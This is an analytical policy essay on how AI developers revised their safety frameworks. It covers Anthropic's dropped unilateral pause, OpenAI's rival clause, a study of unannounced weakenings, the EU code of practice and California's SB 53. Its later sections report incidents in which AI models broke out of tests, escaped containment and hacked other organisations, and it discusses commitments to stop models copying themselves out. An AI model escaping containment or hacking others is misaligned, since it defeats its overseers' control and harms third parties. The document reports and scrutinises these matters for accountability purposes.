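Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mostly of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), before going further. ASL-3, for example, combines filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

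A year later Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. It had promised to evaluate its models every three months but finished the latest round three days late. It extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed tests, and clarified when the interval began. It also admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. This is roughly how defenders of flexible promises think they should work, since the company found a problem with its rule, reported it and made a change. A sceptic would note that a three-day delay is a weak reason to double the interval.

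The same revision loosened Anthropic's promise to pause. In the first version, Anthropic promised to "delay the deployment of new models" or pause their development whenever its safety measures fell behind. In the second, if it could not apply the required safeguards in time, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and one other officer could approve the interim measures. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training if a model in training reached a level that needed better security than the company had. Anthropic was less open about the weaker wording, and Zhu found no mention of it in the company's changelog or other accounts of the revision.

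On 14 May 2025, shortly before applying AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the first time, Anthropic narrowed the level's security standard. That standard had always excluded some attackers as too hard to stop, but the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended footnote excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", so an insider who met either condition was now excluded. The standard no longer covered an unusually skilled engineer acting alone, or an ordinary employee blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month as its first model under ASL-3, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

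Anthropic called the change a minor revision on its versions page and referred readers to the changelog. It also published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, so it did not hide the change. There is also a reasonable case for the change, because engineers who build a model need access to it and no company could easily promise to stop the most capable of them. But Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it, and a company that has just found a standard hard to meet is poorly placed to judge whether it was too strict.

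### Anthropic drops the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral form of that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations.

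Anthropic (2026) began its explanation of the rewrite with what had worked. It said the policy had pushed the company to develop better filters, and that ASL-3 had proved feasible at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require them.

Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this had largely failed. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.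 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use uncertain evidence to convince anyone else.

Government action had been slow too. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its safety framework, it expected to need help from governments at the later safety levels and hoped the dangers would be obvious by then. Instead, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some later safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

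Anthropic had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, and it considered defining them in a way that made compliance simple. It rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP", and changed the promise in public instead. Anthropic deserves credit for this, since defining the levels that way would have been the creative compliance that McBarnet found among British companies.

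The difficulty of the safeguards explains why the old promise would soon have stopped Anthropic, but the promise was meant to do that, and a company that cannot secure a model can still decline to train it. The stronger argument for the change concerns rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, calls the situation a collective action problem, much like the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described, because the risk to the world depends on every developer. If a less careful rival would build the same model a few months later, a lone pause delays the danger only slightly, and the careful company loses its influence. This argument holds only if the rival is close behind and its model would be at least as dangerous.

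Version 3.0 includes that condition. Anthropic will delay development if it is about to produce a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will keep waiting "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". When several companies are close together, as they have been since 2023, that evidence will not exist, so the duty will not apply. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead. The commitment is weakest in a tight race, when a company has the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists the appendix on competitors in its contents.

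In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must address any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. It also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress, though it describes the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Outside experts must review the Risk Reports in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to its models in February. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. These measures give outsiders much more information than before, but they are not a substitute for a promise to stop.

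Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not follow. But he granted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". He is right about the text, but this is awkward for outsiders. The earlier versions earned Anthropic a reputation for restraint because readers took the pause as firm, even though a clause had always made it revocable.

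### OpenAI's clause about rivals and its footnote

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The framework sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels and requires safeguards for each. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, so OpenAI's promise depends on what its rivals do.

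OpenAI reasoned that such a release by a rival would already have raised the risk to the world, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm than before. It would first have to confirm that the release had happened, then judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause much stricter than a simple right to match competitors, but OpenAI decides for itself whether they are met, and the words "comparable" and "meaningfully" leave it plenty of discretion.

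Such clauses can also make one company's safeguards depend on another's conduct. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has allowed itself to consider how much risk its model would add to what competitors already offer, and Meta's early thresholds applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for all the others drops too. One careless release could therefore weaken the safeguards required under several frameworks without anyone breaking a promise. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both arguments are plausible, and the dispute is about whether a careful company's restraint does any good when others show none.

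OpenAI listed the clause about rivals as item 11 of a twelve-item changelog. It did not list a footnote in the same version, under which a model derived from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. A developer can derive a model by "distilling" (training a smaller model on the original's outputs), "fine-tuning" (giving the original extra training for a particular job) or "quantising" (storing the original's numbers less precisely so that it runs more cheaply).

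This is sensible for most derived models, because a compressed copy of a harmless model is usually harmless. Fine-tuning is the exception, since its purpose is to make a model better at something. If OpenAI judged a general model to be just below High in biology and then trained it further on laboratory work, it could use the footnote to treat the new model as safe because the original was judged below High. The word "ordinarily" allows OpenAI to test such a model but does not require it to.

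OpenAI also stopped promising to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The new version contains only a discretionary clause on outside evaluators, and the changelog again omits the change. Yet OpenAI's conduct seems to have improved. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose panel of experts grades AI companies, placed OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, partly because it worked with a wide range of outside testers. But OpenAI could now stop working with them without breaking a promise. The framework's wording became an issue in a later dispute over the model GPT-5.3-Codex.

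### Smaller edits at other companies

Most revisions change a few words at a time. The examples below come from the versions that Zhu and Stelling and colleagues compared.

| Company and date | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress speeding up "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Speeding up "from historical rates" | The threshold no longer has a number or a base period |
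| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Google decides whether to update |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does | Outsiders cannot tell who is responsible |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | A review of the framework "every six months" | "At least every twelve months" | Half as many guaranteed reviews |
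| Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Release becomes possible if safeguards reduce the risk |

Google announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, although it had deleted a number. Microsoft said it was adjusting the timing "to align with regulatory obligations". The European code of practice for AI models requires a review at least every 12 months, so a legal minimum apparently gave Microsoft a reason to promise less than before.

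Meta disclosed the change in its changelog and can defend it. If safeguards reduce a dangerous model's risk to moderate, banning its release serves little purpose. The new version also requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. But this approach depends on Meta judging its own safeguards correctly.

An earlier edit by Meta is harder to defend. In March 2025 it replaced its framework file without changing the version number, so someone who had read the framework in February had no reason to look again. The edit deleted the words "match or" from the description of covered models, leaving only those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Seoul signatories had defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced, so Meta's framework now covered less than the agreement it was written to fulfil.

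### The silent revision rate

Zhu set out to measure how much of this a reader would learn from the companies themselves. The study traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven of the 12 developers that had a framework. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. Commitments with no earlier counterpart counted as additions.

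A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the company had to disclose, or what would follow. Changing "will" to "may" was material, as was dropping one item from a list of tests, but rewording at the same strength was not. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each material change. The answer could be yes, no, or partly, with "partly" meaning that the company named the general subject but didn't say what had happened to it.

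The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number that the account leaves out entirely and *P* the number that it mentions only partly, there are two versions of it:

- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Eight of the 12 pairs came with some kind of account. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64 percent (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30 percent (118 of 392). The other four pairs, all xAI's, had no account.

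| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
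| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Anthropic published more than 14,000 words explaining version 3.0 but still left out 27 of the 86 material changes. It explained the removal of the pause at length but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of that document from the site that hosts it, so readers can see what the company says it changed but cannot verify it.

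Anthropic usually does better because it publishes redlines for most of its revisions. Every edit in a redlined version is visible, so its silent revision rate is zero. To see what the redline contributed, Zhu calculated the rate for the April 2026 revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 as if there had been no redline. The older version contained about 60 commitments, and Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. Anthropic identified three of the five in its written summaries. It mentioned the subject of a fourth, how the company uses staff feedback on its Risk Reports, but not the direction of the change. It left out the fifth, which affects when a model that Anthropic uses only internally must appear in a Risk Report. The silent revision rate is 40 percent if the fourth change counts as silent (the strict rate) and 20 percent if it does not (the lenient rate). Anthropic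 had told readers that its two main updates did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

One of those updates shows how hard it is to tell a clarification from a change. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research had referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the speed of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic confirmed that it meant the speed of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity probably doesn't double the speed of progress, because experiments also need time and computing power. If so, a model would reach the threshold later under the reading Anthropic chose.

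Companies mostly loosened their existing commitments. Of 306 changes to those commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or moved them. Companies also added 173 commitments, and if each counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that loosened a framework falls to about 48 percent. Neither figure measures how much safety a framework provides, because losing a promise to pause counts the same as adding a line about reporting.

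Weakenings were also less visible than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. If visibility had nothing to do with direction and every change were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 45 times. On the lenient measure the gap almost disappears, at 33 percent against 30 percent. So companies were about equally likely to omit weakenings and strengthenings altogether, but they described weakenings vaguely more often. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to conceal anything. The staff who write changelogs may be keener to describe new measures they worked on.

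The study has serious limits. Zhu designed the rules, wrote the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases alone, and no second person coded the changes independently. Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks. Agreement in those checks was good on whether a change was material and on its direction. It was poor on whether a company had announced a change fully or partly, falling below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. These judgements particularly affect the lenient rate, which fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Eight pairs are also too few to show which kind of changelog works best. The individual examples are more reliable than the percentages because Zhu published the old and new wording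 of each.

### Grading the frameworks

Whether a framework gains or loses commitments does not show how strong it is overall. Stelling and colleagues scored the texts of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 percent. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, so it does not reflect the 2026 changes.

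The benchmark was deliberately demanding, since those industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 would have scored 54 percent. Much of the weakness is therefore a matter of choice. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when writing about pausing. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but reply that the purpose of frameworks is accountability.

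Their scores measure only what companies wrote, so a careless company with a polished document would outscore a careful one that publishes little. Other assessors also look at conduct and rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while the AI Lab Watch project gave Meta 5 percent and Google 20. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

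For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold, and that some had cited competitors as the reason. The panel's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change on pausing in version 3.0 of its safety framework.

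That conclusion fits the wording of the four frameworks, but it groups together quite different changes. Anthropic now promises to stop only if it is in the lead, while Meta replaced a ban on releasing high-risk models with a test of whether its safeguards work. One panel member, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further and wrote that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". None of the new texts explicitly permits that, and OpenAI's clause requires the company to find that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

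Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The panel's grades reflect judgement as well as evidence, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers add their own safety controls. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself dangerous. Mistral's complaint about the grading of open models is fair, but it is not relevant to the pause pledges. Anthropic's defence of its own change is in its February post.

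### Learning or retreat

Every company in this section could describe its revisions as learning, and some of the revisions were. Stelling and colleagues point out that unless companies publish changelogs and reasons, outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening. Stated reasons alone do not settle the question, because a company can give a good justification for a change it made for bad reasons. The circumstances of the change would be better evidence.

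Timing is the first thing to consider when judging a revision. A change is more doubtful when it relaxes a duty that is about to apply, because a company has little to gain from correcting a threshold long before any model reaches it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard the month it first applied, and xAI dropped its hacking thresholds a month after releasing a model that exceeded them. Anthropic presented version 3.0 of its framework as a change made before it reached the higher levels, which counts in its favour, although it also expected to have trouble meeting them.

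Another sign is whether the company learned something that outsiders can check. Anthropic's difficulty with the biology thresholds is a real finding about evaluation, and it supports rewriting the thresholds or testing differently. It doesn't by itself support giving up the pause, since Anthropic had handled the same uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The case for giving up the pause rests on competition and slow governments rather than on the safety of Anthropic's models. Version 3.0 seems to me mostly a retreat, though an honest and even justified one.

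If companies revise their frameworks because they have learned from experience, they should strengthen some commitments and weaken others. Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six in its April 2026 revision, after a revision the year before that weakened its framework on balance. OpenAI weakened, removed or moved 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it materially changed in 2025. Some of the 30 may have been impractical, but it would be surprising if an honest review found that nearly all the faults came from being too strict.

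The best evidence is how companies act under the new text, but it takes longer to arrive. Several developers did hold back models or delay training in 2026, in some cases without any clause that clearly required it. A company could supply much of the missing evidence by testing its next model under both the old and new versions of its framework and publishing both results. The change would look like a clarification if both versions led to the same safeguards, but if only the old version would have stopped the release, the public would know that the revision had allowed it.

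A judge could order Apple to produce its internal documents, but nobody had that power over safety frameworks when Anthropic narrowed its security standard or OpenAI wrote its footnote. Outsiders still do not know when either company decided on the change or which models it had in mind.

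## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from AI developers under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. The EU passed the Act before the code was finished, so companies that do not sign must still obey the law. The EU's disinformation code, by contrast, came four years before the Digital Services Act, the law it was later paired with.

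### What the Act requires and what the code adds

The Act's duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, identifies such a model mainly by whether its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and whether it can produce language, images or video.

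Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A smaller group of models carries "systemic risk" because their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers of models in this group must also notify the AI Office, evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These risks include help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, mass manipulation and loss of human control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

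These duties are mostly broad standards, and the code supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the code for turning the Act's general requirements into concrete standards.

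Parts of the safety chapter are concrete. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for a company's first report of a serious incident, counted from the day it learns that its model was involved. The company has two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must also give the AI Office their full safety framework and include a changelog with every update, describing how and why the framework changed. Many of the unannounced changes that Zhu found would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

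Companies that sign the code get an accepted way to prove that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other methods would. But its safety chapter says that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory could keep every commitment and still lose a case under the Act.

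### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its executive Joel Kaplan said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached.

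Both companies are still bound by the Act. xAI must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, and Meta must do so for every duty that applies to its models. Each avoids only the more detailed requirements in the parts of the code it did not sign. For example, the Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, while the code also requires independent outside evaluators in most cases. Kaplan therefore had a point that signing meant accepting more than the Act's text demands. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company outside the code has only the Act's more general wording to guide it.

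### Flexible wording in the safety chapter

The safety chapter still gives companies wide discretion on the most important questions. For example, it requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology that goes beyond "best practice", which it defines as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available.

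A company acting in good faith would look for the most demanding methods that researchers now use to draw out a model's abilities. To test for hacking, it would give the model the tools and extra training that a capable criminal might use. An evasive company could exploit the fact that very few companies build such models. If all of them run shallow tests, shallow tests become best practice, and a slightly better one can pass for state of the art. The chapter also allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out a risk, and the evasive company could treat a low score on a quick quiz as conclusive.

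The chapter limits this in two ways. A signatory must record why it chose a method and show that record to the AI Office on request. The chapter also suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks, whereas OpenAI reportedly compressed its testing of GPT-4o into one week. But the 20 days are an example, and a company can argue that its case is an exception.

The provisions on acceptable risk leave even more to the company. A signatory promises to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are not, it must first reduce them, and if necessary restrict the model or take it off the market. To make this judgement, the company defines measurable tiers of dangerous ability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain how the tiers keep risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors in its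 tests.

Suppose a company defines two tiers for biology. At the lower tier, a model can help a trained biologist reproduce a known virus, and at the higher tier, it can help a beginner design a new virus. A careful company would require strong safeguards at the lower tier and start work on them before its model reached that tier. An evasive company would call the lower tier acceptable with light safeguards and put its real limit at the higher tier, which no model has reached. As its models approached that limit, it could redefine the tier and record this in the changelog. The AI Office would see the change, but the chapter does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

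The code's promise has one advantage over the companies' own frameworks, because it makes no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic's policy now makes a pause depend on whether the company is ahead, but as a signatory Anthropic has still promised not to proceed while risks are unacceptable. This constrains Anthropic less than it seems to, because the company itself decides whether risks are unacceptable, and it could argue that a model adds little risk when a rival already sells a similar one.

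The chapter also reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The company can do without outside evaluators, give outsiders less access after release, skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office and publish no summary. To qualify, the new model must create no materially different danger that the company can foresee. It must score no higher than the older model on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

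This provision spares an honest developer from repeating months of work on a compressed copy of a model that outsiders have already examined. An evasive company could use it to raise capabilities gradually, because the appendix does not require it to keep comparing new models with the original, so each release could become the reference for the next. After ten releases that each scored 2 percent above the last, the newest model would score about 22 percent above the original, and outside evaluators might have seen only the original. A benchmark on which every recent model scores nearly full marks would hide the difference. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can even serve as the reference without having gone through the code's assessment.

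These conditions are still much tighter than OpenAI's footnote on derived models. The company must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office and allow for uncertainty. But if the older model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another reference or carry out the duties it skipped. That is a long time when new models appear every few months.

### How the code is to be interpreted

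Several of these evasions depend on reading the text literally. In recital (i) of the code's safety chapter, signatories agree that all commitments must be "interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". According to the recital, this purposive interpretation is "particularly important" because AI changes so quickly. The recital also ties the chapter to any guidance that the AI Office issues on the Act. The word "appropriate", a common hedge in company frameworks, is also defined by purpose, as "suitable and necessary" to achieve the aim of assessing or reducing the risk.

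This improves on the companies' own documents. A developer that reached a much stronger model in ten small steps could not easily defend each step on its own, since the exemption is meant to avoid duplicate work, not to keep outsiders away from such a model. Nor could a signatory easily complain, as Apple does in the American case, that nobody warned it that purpose would count, because it agreed to that in writing.

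The clause only partly solves the problem. It helps most when a company exploits how something is categorised, and least where the text asks for a judgement. Two honest engineers could agree that the purpose is to "mitigate" risk and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster is acceptable. A company can also draw arguments from other recitals, such as the principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

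The clause is also legally weaker than the anti-circumvention clause in the Digital Markets Act, which is binding. The AI Office can cite a broken commitment as evidence, but to fine a company for inadequate safeguards it must show a breach of the AI Act.

### Powers and first requests

The AI Office could not penalise model providers during the first year of their duties, but it has had enforcement powers since August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can first require a provider to hand over documents and other information by a deadline, with possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and then evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient. It can also demand corrective measures and, in extreme cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission*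 (2026).

Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. That percentage is half the maximum under the Digital Services Act and less than a third of the maximum under the Digital Markets Act, so the threat to a company's sales may matter more than the fines. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a single penalty.

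Outsiders have limited ways to start a case. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties on model providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously through a separate tool.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reported that more than 30 companies received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said the split was about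 ten on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Chinese companies were among the recipients. She also said the requests came with guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation.

In October the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic became public. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Office helped write the new questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the Office asked about "all instances in which models breached containment", effects on the EU, and changes to the companies' safety practices. The request for "all instances" suggests that the Commission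 did not trust the public disclosures to be complete.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January 2027. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not announced a finding of breach or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

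### Models that escape from tests

The first case may depend on whether the Act applies. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers models that escaped during a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a narrower view from a Commission official, who said that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested another way the Act could apply, by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

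Under the official's position, a company would learn whether its test fell under the Act only after the test had gone wrong, when it would be too late for the precautions that matter. The lawyers' position is worse for public safety, because a model can do serious damage before anyone sells it.

The code covers development before release more clearly than the Act does. Signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including "during development that occurs before" it reaches the market. They also promise to isolate models to prevent them from copying themselves out, and the code's definition of "insider threats" includes AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up to these commitments. If they now rely on the Act's research exemption, they will be using the law to defend conduct that their voluntary promises covered. They may well be entitled to do so, because the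 code cannot widen the Act's scope.

### Too loose and too vague

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter arguing that the strictest duties depend too much on what providers declare about themselves. The letter came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy groups, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They wanted the EU to be able to check providers' claims, for example on computing power and test results, and to use every enforcement measure up to fines and removal from the market. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is also a campaigner.

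The objection holds for the three provisions above, since in each the company makes the first judgement and writes the report. The AI Office could test some claims by evaluating models, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments for this. Its capacity to do so is uncertain. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

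Companies, by contrast, worry that they could try to comply and still fail, which is partly why Meta refused to sign the code. The "state of the art" changes every few months and by definition exceeds what most companies do, and no authority certifies in advance that a method is good enough. The Commission sent its guidance on outside evaluation more than a year after the duty to evaluate had begun, though careful companies had reason to want it sooner.

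Both complaints are partly right, because the terms have no settled meaning yet. The AI Office chairs a task force of signatories that could agree on some of that meaning, and guidance could supply more. But as Kaplow argued, a standard gets much of its content when someone applies it to a real case, and the Commission has not yet decided a case.

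## California's frontier AI law and its suit against OpenAI

Since 1 January 2026, a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework has been violating a California statute. This ties a company's promises to the law more directly than in Europe, where a company that breaks the code of practice has not necessarily broken the AI Act. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, he relied on much older state laws against misleading and endangering the public.

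### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a thousand times the figure the EU uses to identify a general-purpose model. Later training on the same model counts towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The main duties fall only on "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

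A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights, and the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer must also comply with the framework, which turns a promise it wrote itself into a legal duty. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification.

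The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The Act treats a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through such things as a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades control.

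The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so a customer, a victim or a campaign group cannot enforce a framework under the Act. Employees, however, can sue if a company punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own safety frameworks but sets no minimum level of safety, which gives them a reason to word their commitments vaguely. For example, one developer might write that outside specialists will test every model for at least 20 working days, while another writes that it will arrange outside testing "where appropriate". Both have described their approach, as the Act requires. If each then releases a model after three days of tests by its own staff, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not.

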